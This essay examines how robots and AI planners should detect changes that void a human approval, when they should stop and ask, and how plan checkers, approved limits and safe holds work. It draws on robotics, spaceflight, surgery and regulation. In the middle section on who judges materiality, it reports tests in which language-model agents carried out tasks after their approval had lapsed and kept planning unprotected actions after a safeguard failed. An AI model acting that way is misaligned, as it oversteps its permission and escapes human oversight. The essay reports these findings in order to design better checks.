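
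Software can also miss an error that appears in both the approval record and the new observation. Suppose the camera misidentifies rack R2 as R1 when the technician approves the plan, and again at pickup. The record and the new observation will match, and the robot will take the wrong samples. Showing the technician a clear photograph of the rack at approval gives them a chance to notice the error.

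*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, explains that a plan check depends on accurate information about the scene and complete rules, both of which must remain valid while the robot works. The survey therefore doesn't treat a plan check as a substitute for safeguards on individual commands.

### When the plan stays the same but the motion changes

Even a perfect comparison of plan texts can miss a wrong movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a learned policy that writes a short text plan and then generates the motion to carry it out. In one example, the plan correctly specified a can of soup, but the gripper picked up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks in one set of tests, the text plans were always correct, and most failures came from the motion.

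Their system, SEAL, compares the likely result of a movement with the text before the robot moves:

1. The policy proposes ten possible series of movements for the next part of its plan.
2. A simulator predicts where each series would leave the objects.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the text plan, the starting image and the predicted final image, and judges whether the result fits the plan.
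4. The robot carries out the first series that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97 percent of trials on familiar tasks. Its success rate fell to 45 percent when the camera position and background changed, which was still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. With ten candidates, the process took about 347 milliseconds, fast enough to run before a grasp but not before every motor command.

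The experiments all ran in simulation, where the software could predict a movement's result very accurately. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, and that model could be wrong. The researchers also found that the vision-language model made mistakes about fine contact between the gripper and an object, and in scenes where something blocked the view.

SEAL would need two changes to serve as a check on an approval. It compares the motion with the policy's own text, so if that text was "pick up R2", a movement towards R2 would pass even if the technician had approved a different step. The software should instead compare the motion with the step the technician approved. It should also examine the whole movement, because a comparison of the first and last images can't show whether the arm carried R1 over an open flask on the way.

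A faster method compares the robot's movements with a path drawn in advance. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) presents VERITAS, in which a vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on the first camera image. The learned policy then repeatedly proposes five short movements, and the software projects each onto the image and chooses the one closest to the path. Each comparison takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model runs only before the robot starts.

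Zhang and Shah report that VERITAS improved success rates by an average of 12.6 percent in simulation and 35 percent on real robots, over 1,160 trials in total. The study measured whether the robot completed its task, so it doesn't show how well the line could be used to detect a departure from an approval. Still, a technician could understand and approve a line on a photograph, but not Helix's vector of numbers.

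The line needs a limit on how far the robot may stray from it. VERITAS always chooses the best of its five candidate movements, even if all of them are poor. A robot acting on an approval should stop if none of the five stays close enough to the line. The image also flattens the scene, so an arm could match the line exactly in the image while moving too high or too low.

The line stays fixed after the task starts, and Zhang and Shah acknowledge that this could cause trouble in a rapidly changing scene. If someone pushes R1 ten centimetres to the left, the correct grasp will no longer be on the line, and a gripper that follows the line may close on empty air. The software should then check R1's identity and the space around it, and draw a new line. The limits in the approval record determine whether the technician has to approve the new line.

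### Who should judge whether a change is material

The model that rewrote the plan is an obvious candidate for checking whether the approval still applies. It has the old plan, the new one and the reason for the change, and it may detect a problem that nobody listed in advance. For example, it could flag that moving a trolley with an open flask on it is riskier than moving an empty one.

Santos-Grueiro's tests give a good reason not to let a model decide alone whether an approval still applies. Five models carried out office-style tasks under a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run, the approval or one of the conditions changed. Without notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid permission in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With timely notice, the figures were 1 and 0.

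In some of the runs without a notice, the models had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the 14 cases where they had one, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The newer models were good at respecting a change once they had been told about it, but they often failed to look for one, so separate software should check for changes.

A notice doesn't work for every model. Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected actions after a verified message that the safeguard had failed, though the models in those tests were mostly older or smaller. Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict of roles seen at San Onofre by not letting an agent define its own approved outcome or report what it changed, because the check would then rely on the agent's own word.

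A separate checking model avoids some of this because it didn't write the plan and can check things that fixed rules omit. For example, SEAL's checker can assess whether a picture shows soup in a basket without a rule about soup.

A model's judgment is only as good as the evidence it receives. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of actions to judge before execution. One action in each pair was clean and the other had a hidden effect, but the model received identical information about both, so it couldn't tell them apart. It stopped 30 of the faulty actions but also 30 of the clean ones, and let the other 8 of each through. A comparison made after execution classified all 38 pairs correctly.

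A second model reading only the robot's plan would also have difficulty noticing the error if the plan specified R1 and the gripper was about to take R2. The laboratory should give the second model the approval record and new images, preferably from a different camera. Even then, both models may misread an unclear image in the same way.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an engineer can test them before the robot starts work. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a checker that steps through a robot's plan symbolically. It tracks where the robot and objects are, what the robot is holding, which doors are open and how close people are. Some conditions must hold throughout the plan, and others just before a particular action. If the plan breaks a condition, the checker identifies the step and the condition, and rejects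 the plan if repeated repairs fail.

This would work well for "handle only R1" or "stay at least a metre from people". It would miss a hazard that nobody included, as Shu's results on the wider tests suggest. It would also give the wrong answer if the camera registered a closed door as open or failed to detect a person.

A laboratory can combine fixed rules, the checking model and the planning model. The fixed rules should determine whether the robot may continue, because an engineer can inspect them. Either model should be able to change "continue" to "hold" or "ask", but not to override a refusal. If the checking model stops the robot because an open flask is beside R1, and the technician agrees that this matters, an engineer can add open flasks to the rules.

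This arrangement will produce more questions than fixed rules alone, since either model can raise a false alarm. The laboratory should record which model stopped the robot and what the technician decided. If one model stops 40 errands and the technician finds nothing wrong in 39, the engineer has reason to change that model's threshold or the evidence it receives, after considering how much harm the remaining errand would have done.

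## Approving alternatives and limits in advance

At nine o'clock, the technician can foresee many of the events that would make the robot ask for a fresh approval, such as a closed corridor or a worn gripper. The technician can deal with these events before the robot leaves the dock by approving either a conditional plan or a set of limits. A conditional plan adds reviewed branches, such as "if the north corridor is closed, use the south one". Approved limits are bounds on places, objects, tools, time and effects, and the planning software may choose any steps that stay within them.

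### The errand as a conditional plan

The technician could keep the six steps and add four branches:

- If the north corridor is closed, take the south corridor, provided nobody is at the bench beside it. If somebody is there, ask.
- If R1 isn't on the bench, scan the racks on the two neighbouring benches. If none of them is R1, ask.
- If the padded gripper is out of service, fit the suction gripper and use the vacuum setting that an engineer has tested on R1.
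- If a trolley blocks the cold-store door, push it into the marked bay, provided it is empty and belongs to the technician's team. Otherwise, ask.

The robot can follow any of these branches without a new approval because the technician has already reviewed the steps in each one. The software still has to confirm that the branch's condition holds. Otherwise, the robot could take the south corridor because it was quicker, even though the north one was open.

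A branch helps only with an event that somebody thought of. If a stack of boxes blocks the cold-store door, the branch about trolleys doesn't apply, and the robot has to ask.

### How branches multiply

Three of these contingencies are whether the north corridor is open, whether the padded gripper works and whether the door is clear. If each can be true or false regardless of the others, the errand has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible runs. In two of the eight, the robot carries R1 along the south corridor with the suction gripper, which is the risky combination if that corridor has a ramp.

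A plan with n independent yes-or-no contingencies has 2ⁿ possible runs. Ten contingencies give 1,024 runs, which would take a technician about 17 hours to review at one minute each. This growth is easy to miss in the written plan because each new contingency adds only one line.

The technician could check every pair of contingencies instead. Ten contingencies form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 cases. Checking them would reveal the problem with the gripper and the ramp, but not a danger that depends on three contingencies at once.

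Another option is to review only the likely runs. If each of the ten contingencies occurs on 10 percent of errands, about 93 percent of errands involve two or fewer. Only 56 of the 1,024 possible runs (1 + 10 + 45) have two or fewer, so the technician could approve those and have the robot ask whenever a third contingency arises. The 93 percent figure assumes that the contingencies are independent, but a power cut could both close a corridor's automatic doors and disable the suction pump.

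### The errand as approved limits

In the other form, the technician approves bounds instead of sequences:

| Limit on | What the technician approves |
|---|---|
| Places | Any route through the two corridors, at least a metre from people, and no entry to the clean room or the darkroom |
| Objects | Pick up only the rack with R1's barcode; open and close the cold-store door; push the team's own empty trolleys |
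| Tools | The padded or the suction gripper, each at its tested setting, with no use of the suction gripper on the ramp |
| Time | Start by 9:30, finish by 10:00, and keep the cold-store door open for no more than a minute at a time |
| Effects | At the end, R1 is on shelf 2, the door is closed, any trolley the robot moved is in the marked bay, and nothing else has moved |

These five rows cover far more than 1,024 runs, including routes around obstacles that nobody listed. But the technician has to accept everything within the limits, just as a drone's deviation threshold is safe only if somebody has checked the space it allows. Software must also be able to test each limit, which rules out limits like "use a sensible route".

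The two forms cover the technician's four changes as follows:

| Change | Conditional plan | Approved limits |
|---|---|---|
| Move the trolley | Covered if it is empty and the team's own | Covered if it is empty and the team's own |
| Take R2 in place of R1 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pass the occupied bench | Not covered | Covered if the robot can stay a metre away |
| Use the suction gripper | Covered at the tested setting | Covered at the tested setting, except on the ramp |

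Neither form covers R2, because the technician wants particular samples. The occupied bench is a harder case because the technician can accept a slower delivery, but can't accept vibration on behalf of a colleague who is weighing powder. The laboratory should therefore let people at a bench mark it as closed to the robot, and the limit on places should exclude any marked bench.

### Judging many runs at once

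A simulator could run the errand 1,000 times, varying which corridor is closed and how long each drive takes. Because the technician can't review every run, the software could show them the slowest run, the closest approach to a person and the runs in which the robot would have asked for approval.

If the robot never drops R1 in N independent simulated runs, its true drop rate in the simulator could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 runs, that is 0.3 percent, or 15 drops in 5,000 errands. The real robot's drop rate could be even higher if the simulator leaves out suction cup leaks.

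NASA used simulation to check two drives by its Perseverance rover in December 2025. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that generative AI chose the waypoints, a job human planners normally do. Engineers then ran the commands on a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than half a million telemetry variables, according to Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*. Checking that many variables suggests they examined the rover's behaviour closely, but it doesn't show how many different Martian conditions they tried. A replica also can't reveal a patch of soft sand that is missing from its terrain data.

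Formal checking covers every run that a model of the errand allows, not just a sample. This is efficient because many runs pass through the same state. Once the robot is at the cold-store door with R1 in the padded gripper, the check may no longer depend on which corridor it used. The checker either establishes that a rule holds in every run or returns a run that breaks it, such as one with the suction gripper on the ramp, and a technician can read that run in a minute.

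The guarantee still depends on the model being accurate. If the model describes the ramp as level, the checker will approve a dangerous run. Formal checking suits fixed rules, such as "never pick up a rack other than R1", while simulation is more useful for quantities that vary, such as how long the samples stay out of the cold.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

Those AI-planned drives demonstrated planning done on Earth. Perseverance also has an onboard planner, which has controlled its everyday schedule since October 2023. When Mars is more than 200 million miles from Earth, a radio signal can take about 18 minutes to arrive, so the rover can't wait for instructions every time an activity runs late.

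NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the system, and Chien, who works there, describes it in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025). Under the earlier method, ground staff gave each activity a fixed time. They couldn't predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be, so they added generous margins, and the rover often sat idle or heated its instruments longer than necessary.

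Staff now send a plan of activities and mark where the timing is flexible. They can also label activities as optional, to be done only if there is enough energy or time. The planner decides when each activity starts, when to heat the equipment for it and when the rover sleeps. For instance, if an instrument warms up early, its observation can start early, provided staff have marked the timing as flexible.

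The planner makes a new schedule when a plan starts, when the rover wakes and when a timer runs out. It also reschedules if an activity fails, or if one finishes earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount. It can change much of the day's schedule, but it arranges only activities that scientists and engineers have requested.

Like the technician's branches, this freedom creates too many possibilities to check individually. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day. If each revision had only two possible results, a day could go 65,536 different ways. The developers therefore had to choose a limited number of tests.

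The developers mostly tested individual capabilities, and also converted plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars into the new form. Three short trials on Mars followed in 2023, and more than 150 staff completed over ten hours of training before the planner took over. The developers also proved that the scheduling program always finishes. They rejected a feature that would have made rescheduling more effective, because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

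In *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) simulated schedules many times under uncertain conditions to see how a day might turn out. They used the results to choose settings that would still work when the rover had to reschedule. The mission planned to use these techniques on the ground.

Staff also have to look for brittle plans. In one of Chien's examples, imaging runs late and delays a drive past its latest permitted start. Staff can prevent this by setting a cut-off time for imaging. A laboratory could have a similar problem if the robot spent so long searching for R1 that it could no longer finish by 10:00, even though the search broke no limit.

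Very tight limits have a drawback on Mars too. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning tools add a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The rover then uses more energy because it wakes sooner and has to keep the equipment warm.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling. In an informal analysis of more than 300 of those days, the rover completed 96 percent of its optional activities, which added about 7.7 percent to the planned work. Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced staff to return to the old method. By December 2025, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 days.

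These figures come from the organisation that built the system, and they don't include a controlled comparison with the old method. Still, two years of daily use is strong evidence that people can approve a set of possible schedules without seeing the one the rover will follow. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory robot, which works around people and could pick up the wrong samples. A laboratory could start by giving its robot the same wide freedom over timing that the rover's planner has.

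### Predetermined changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get certain later changes authorised in advance. They submit a predetermined change control plan with the application to market the device. The latest version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that it describe:

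- the planned changes to the device
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission for each one. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers otherwise need a new submission each time they want to modify a device significantly. A significant change outside the plan therefore still needs one. The guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help manufacturers tell which changes need a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

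Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays. Its plan might cover retraining on images from another make of scanner, but that wouldn't permit the company to add tumour detection. The technician's suction gripper could have a plan in the same three parts:

| Part of the plan | X-ray software | Suction gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain on images from another make of scanner | Use the suction gripper if the padded one fails |
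| Method | Test on images kept out of training, with a pass mark set in advance | Lift R1 two centimetres, hold it for ten seconds and check that the vacuum stays steady |
| Impact | The software may miss more fractures in some patients, so test each group separately | R1 could fall if the vacuum fails, so carry it low and avoid the ramp |

Unlike the technician's limits, the row on method allows the suction gripper only if it passes a lifting test that day. If the vacuum drops during the ten seconds, the robot should put R1 down and ask. A manufacturer can take weeks to validate an update, but the robot needs a result at once, so an engineer has to design and try out the test beforehand.

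### Reaching a limit under Directive 3000.09

Even well-chosen limits will sometimes be impossible to keep. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon system will complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. A system that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

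The Department of Defense's earlier wording mentioned only the time limit. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the current directive adds the geographic limit and allows for others. He also notes that it replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which requires less certainty that a weapon will stay within the limits.

This wording may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and requires the Secretary to review it every year. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 text unchanged.

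The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that aren't weapons, so a laboratory has no duty to follow it. But the rule is a good one for a robot, especially if the software applies it early. Suppose the robot is at the bench at 9:52 and needs five minutes to reach the cold store, two to deliver R1 and four to return to the dock. It would finish at 10:03, three minutes late, so it should ask the technician while R1 is still on the bench. If it didn't check the time limit until 10:00, it would already be on its way back, and the technician could no longer postpone the errand.

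The directive also generally requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A laboratory should likewise review its standing limits when it moves the robot to another floor or replaces the software that detects people, because those limits were approved for the earlier setup.

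### How broad the limits should be

An approval can become a formality if its limits are too broad. If the technician accepts "any safe route and any suitable tool", the planning model decides what is safe and suitable. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't specify what level is appropriate or who decides.

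Narrow limits can defeat the purpose of approval too, because the person approving may soon press "yes" without reading the requests. If a laboratory runs 40 errands a day and the robot has to ask twice on each, that person gets 80 requests, or one every six minutes of an eight-hour day. Waiting for approval can also do harm. Under a US memorandum on defences against drones, described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delays in approval as an operational risk, and the armed services must not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".

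Broad limits are hardest to defend when they are vague. "Any route on this map that stays a metre from people" is broad, but it is precise enough for software to identify a route that breaks it. Before approving a set of limits, the technician should be able to describe a plausible plan that the limits would rule out. If the technician can't think of one, the limits probably don't usefully restrict the robot.

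How much choice an approval gives the planner should also depend on what could go wrong. A bad choice among empty corridors does little harm, so the laboratory can allow many of them and avoid many questions. But a bad choice of rack could ruin an experiment, so the technician should keep that limit narrow and accept the occasional interruption.

Precise limits don't fully answer the objection, because a technician who sees the same five rows every morning will stop reviewing them. Dividing the decision would be more realistic. An engineer and the laboratory staff could review the simulations and formal checks, then approve the standing limits for, say, three months. The technician would approve only the details of each errand, such as R1 and shelf 2, and the screen would highlight anything unusual that day.

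When the three months are over, the group should review how the robot used the leeway they gave it. If it took the south corridor on 60 of the last 100 errands, the route they approved as an occasional detour has become the normal one, and they should reassess it as the normal route.

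## Stopping, asking again, and what it costs

Even well-chosen limits won't cover everything a robot runs into. When a material change falls outside them, the approval is void for at least part of the plan. Except in an emergency, the robot should reach a safe hold, record which steps it has completed, show the technician what changed and why, and wait for an answer before resuming the old plan, following a revised one or abandoning the errand.

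### Reaching a safe hold

The robot can stop safely in an empty corridor, but stopping elsewhere can do harm. Suppose the approval becomes void while the robot is at the cold store with R1 in its gripper and the door open. If it stops there, everyone's samples get warm, possibly for an hour if the technician is at lunch. A power failure during that hour could make the gripper drop the rack.

The right hold depends on what the robot is doing. If the laboratory has fitted a chilled box to the robot's base, the holds might be:

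| What the robot is doing | Harm if it freezes | Safe hold |
|---|---|---|
| Driving with R1 in the gripper | R1 gets warm and the robot may block a doorway | Put R1 in the chilled box and wait in a marked bay |
| Standing at the open cold store | The whole store gets warm | Back away, check that nobody is inside, close the door, then put R1 in the chilled box |
| Pushing an approved trolley | The trolley may block an exit | Finish the push if the bay is clear; otherwise stay and call someone |
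| Holding R1 with an uncertain grip | R1 gets warm, but moving it could drop it | Stay still and call someone |

In the last row, freezing is the less harmful option. The operator in *RoboRSI* set a similar rule for a robot that has lost its grip on an object.

Most of these holds involve movement, so somebody has to approve them before the errand starts. Otherwise the planning model would choose new actions just when the robot has lost its permission. Before each step, the software should also check that the robot could still reach a hold afterwards. For example, if someone has left a bottle in the chilled box, the robot shouldn't pick up R1.

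A hold can also expire. If the box stays cold for two hours, the technician has at most two hours to answer, minus the time the robot needs to take R1 somewhere else.

### Showing what changed and why

The robot's record should separate finished steps from interrupted ones and include anything the robot did during its hold. If the robot closed the cold-store door while holding but recorded only "Step 4 done, step 5 not started", it could resume at step 5 and try to put R1 through the closed door.

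For the blocked door, the request to the technician could contain:

- **Done so far:** Steps 1 to 3. R1 is in the chilled box, which will stay cold until 11:40.
- **Found:** A trolley is against the cold-store door, with an open flask on it. A photograph from 9:41 shows both.
- **Proposed:** Push the trolley into the marked bay, then continue from step 4.
- **Unchanged:** R1, the padded gripper and shelf 2.
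- **If nobody answers by 10:00:** Take R1 back to the refrigerator beside the bench.

The photograph lets the technician check the reason for the change, because a model's explanation could be wrong. For example, the "flask" might be an empty beaker. The list of unchanged items should come from software that compares the two plans, for the same reason that controllers relay clearances word for word.

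*When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) describes a map display for a similar decision. A person chooses how a robot should balance speed, stealth and fuel as it crosses an area with enemies. When the software proposes a new route, the map shows where the robot is, the path it has travelled, the rest of the current route as a dashed line and the new route as a solid one. A row of coloured arrows shows how far the route has drifted from the balance the person first chose. A similar record would help the technician notice accumulated drift.

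The display has two buttons, one to stay with the current path and one to switch, and the person can also pause the robot at any time. But Shaikh and Goodrich recognise that sometimes neither path will match what the person wants. The technician's screen therefore needs at least four choices: approve the change, keep the old plan and wait, edit the new plan, or abandon the errand. Abandoning the errand also needs a plan, because R1 still has to end up somewhere cold.

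### Why silence isn't consent

A technician who doesn't answer may have agreed, but may also be in a meeting, have a flat phone battery or not have understood the question, and the software can't tell which. If the robot pushed the trolley after ten minutes without an answer, it might do so only because the technician was still in a meeting.

Most proposed changes are probably fine, and a robot that waits for an answer to every one gets less done. This is a practical reason to count silence as approval, but the laboratory can instead approve in advance, as a limit, any kind of change it would let the robot make when nobody objects. The robot then doesn't have to wait ten minutes for objections either.

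The laboratory needs a rule for what the robot does when nobody answers in time. The robot could ask a second person with authority over the errand after ten minutes, and carry out the approved fallback after twenty. It may take R1 back to a refrigerator without an answer because somebody agreed to that before it set off.

### STAR and the 3 mm rule

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stops to compare its plan with the scene after every stitch. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how it joins two cut ends of bowel through small openings in the abdomen. One robot arm holds a suturing tool and another holds the cameras. Bowel is soft and moves as the patient breathes, so a plan that was right for one stitch may be wrong for the next.

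The procedure runs as follows:

1. The software waits for a pause in the breathing and records the tissue's shape in three dimensions. Fluorescent markers show where the corners are.
2. It works out two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, 3 mm apart, and the other adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also predicts whether the tool would collide with the tissue.
3. The operator chooses a plan.
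4. The robot places one stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight.
5. The camera takes a new image. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software asks the operator to start a new planning and approval step. Otherwise, it suggests reusing the plan.

The 3 mm figure is based on the tool's jaw. A larger shift exceeds half the length that fits in the jaw, so a stitch placed under the old plan could miss. Setting a deviation threshold this way is better than picking a round number, because it marks the point at which the plan could fail.

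The software compares each new image with the first one taken under the current plan, so small shifts that add up to more than 3 mm also trigger the request.

The timing is also sensible, because the software makes the comparison after a stitch is complete, so the operator isn't deciding about a new plan while the needle is halfway through the bowel. But the rule covers only position. Tissue that had begun to bleed without moving would pass, and the operator would have to notice the bleeding on camera.

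### What STAR's supervision cost

Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on artificial bowel, which they moved to imitate breathing and pulled out of shape three times during each test. Four surgeons did the same job with hand-held instruments and with a da Vinci, a robot whose every movement the surgeon controls.

| Artificial bowel | STAR | Hand-held instruments | da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
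| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time in minutes | 55.4 | 51.1 | 32.0 |

The paper reports that STAR did more than 83 percent of the suturing autonomously, compared with 57.8 percent for the team's earlier system. The 83 percent is the share of stitches on artificial bowel that were right at the first attempt (98 of 118). For the other 20, the operator stopped the robot and adjusted its position. The stitches counted as autonomous include those made under a plan that the operator had chosen and was supervising.

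The team then operated on five live pigs, four with STAR and one by hand as a control. All five survived the planned week. STAR got 57 of 86 stitches right at the first attempt, or 66 percent, and the surgeon in the control operation got 12 of 21, or 57 percent. One control animal is too few for a comparison. But STAR's own rate fell from 83 percent on artificial tissue to 66 percent in live pigs, which shows how much a test on artificial tissue can overstate a robot's performance. The researchers list causes including swollen tissue that didn't fit in the jaw, leaking gas and a bending tool.

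They had also added human checks for the live animals. The operator adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. Each firing is a good place for an extra approval because the needle hole is the part of the procedure that nobody can undo.

On artificial bowel, replanning and supervision added 19.66 minutes per sample, about a third of the total. In the live pigs, STAR took 62 minutes on average, including 8.5 for planning and 10.2 for supervision. The paper doesn't report how many times the tissue crossed the 3 mm line, but it does report an average of three plans per pig, including the first, so a typical operation had at most about two replans. Each plan took nearly three minutes, though most of that may have been camera and software time rather than the operator thinking.

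Without any planning or supervision, the operations would still have averaged about 43 minutes, compared with 25.6 for the control. STAR was also slow because its makers had limited its speed for safety.

### SRT-H and supervision by interruption

Three years later, a team that included Axel Krieger, one of STAR's developers, gave a surgical robot much more freedom to correct itself. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two learned policies to clip and cut during gallbladder removal. The upper policy generates instructions in ordinary language, and the lower one turns them into movement.

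According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the upper policy produces two instructions at a time, one giving the next task and the other a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A flag determines which one the lower policy follows. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both of the gallbladder's tubes, and the upper policy redirects it to one.

The system completed the procedure on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without human intervention. The gallbladders were new to it, but they were no longer inside an animal, so there was no breathing and no real bleeding. With zero failures in eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

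An operator couldn't approve these changes one by one. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper policy makes a new decision every three seconds. It chose the right next step 97 percent of the time and the right correction 70 percent of the time. The robot still paused for people to load clips and change tools. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure.

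The surgeon's role therefore changes from approving a plan to interrupting one. Krieger told Science Friday, a radio programme, that the surgeon would supervise and could always stop the robot and take over. This works only if the surgeon notices the mistake in time. STAR stops and waits for a human to decide when the tissue has moved too far, but a supervisor who looks away from SRT-H for three seconds could miss one of the robot's decisions entirely.

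The Robot Report contrasts SRT-H with STAR, which it says follows "a rigid, predetermined surgical plan". That is a little unfair to STAR, which did make new plans but asked about them. SRT-H is certainly more adaptable, but in a laboratory the two designs would suit different layers of the plan, SRT-H's for small corrections to a grasp and STAR's for a change of rack. A surgeon could similarly approve SRT-H's 17 steps and their order in advance and leave the corrections within each step to the robot.

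Neither system represents what most hospitals use. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, which means no autonomy. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that some of the SRT-H team have since published for training robots on the same operation.

### Radiotherapy replanned for the day

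Cancer clinics face a slower version of STAR's problem. They usually plan a course of radiotherapy from a scan taken beforehand, but the bladder fills, the bowel moves and the tumour may shrink. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient again on the treatment couch, and software outlines the tumour and nearby organs and calculates a new plan for that day's anatomy.

A radiation oncologist normally checks the outlines and chooses between the original plan and the new one. Staff also check the dose calculation before treatment. The software can show the dose that each plan would deliver to the patient as they are that day, which makes choosing easier than answering a bare "approve this change?" A laboratory could similarly show the technician when R1 would arrive, and what the robot would have to move, under each plan.

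The whole process can take tens of minutes, and the patient's bladder keeps filling while people review the plan. Clinics may take another image just before treatment to check that the new plan still fits. The technician's robot should likewise recheck the scene when approval arrives, since somebody may have parked another trolley in the marked bay.

Doctors can't easily attend every daily session, so some clinics train radiographers to approve the day's plan under a written protocol and call a doctor about anything outside it. A laboratory could similarly let a trained colleague respond to the robot's requests in the technician's place, as long as it records which changes that colleague may approve.

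### Asking when the route no longer fits

A robot can ask at fixed times or wait until something has gone wrong. Shaikh and Goodrich define three events that could make it stop and ask:

- A set time has passed.
- The current route no longer matches the balance of aims that the person chose, for example because an enemy has moved closer to a route meant to be stealthy.
- The new route passes an obstacle on the other side. (Mathematicians say that such routes belong to different homotopy classes, because nobody could slide one onto the other without crossing the obstacle.)

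In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, Shaikh and Goodrich compared these events by showing 50 online participants three still pictures of each. The participants rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked, and how likely they were to recommend the new path, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

Stops at fixed times had an average rating of 2.87, close to neutral (lower ratings are better). Stops made because the new route passed on the other side of an obstacle averaged 1.81. For stops made because the route no longer matched the person's aims, the paper reports an average of 1.82, but the six results in its table average 2.01. Participants were still significantly happier about being asked for either of these reasons than at a fixed time.

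One of the fixed-time pictures did nearly as well as the others, with 2.04 for satisfaction and 1.92 for the new path. So people may not object to a timed question if it happens to arrive when there is something to decide. We can't conclude much more from the study, because nobody had to interrupt their own work to answer and nothing depended on the choice.

The second event is closest to a materiality test, because it depends on how well the route fits the person's reasons for choosing it. It can occur even when the route hasn't changed. The third would help the technician when there is an occupied bench on the other side of an obstacle, but it would also stop the robot for a detour around the far side of an empty table.

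### KnowNo and asking when unsure

A robot can also ask whenever its planning model is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo that lets the user set how often the robot should succeed, which affects how often it asks. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one.

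The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. These scores can be badly overconfident, so the researchers calibrate them on cases for which they know the right answer:

1. For each case, subtract the right option's score from 1. The result is large when the model gave the right answer a low score.
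2. Sort the results from smallest to largest. With N cases and an acceptable failure rate ε, take the result at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
4. If one option is left, do it. Otherwise, ask.

With 400 cases and a 15 percent failure rate, q is the 341st result. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. If "pick up R1" scores 0.55 and "pick up R2" scores 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks. The researchers add two refinements to this basic version. They adjust ε so that the guarantee holds for one particular set of calibration cases with 99 percent probability, and for a task of several steps they use the lowest score in the sequence.

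The method works even with a poor model, because low scores for right answers raise q, which makes the robot ask more often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. The researchers set the target success rate at 75 percent, and the robot succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked. It asked for help on 58 percent of steps and in 92 percent of trials. With a simpler method that had a similar success rate, the robot asked on 72 percent of steps and in every trial. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10 to 24 percent.

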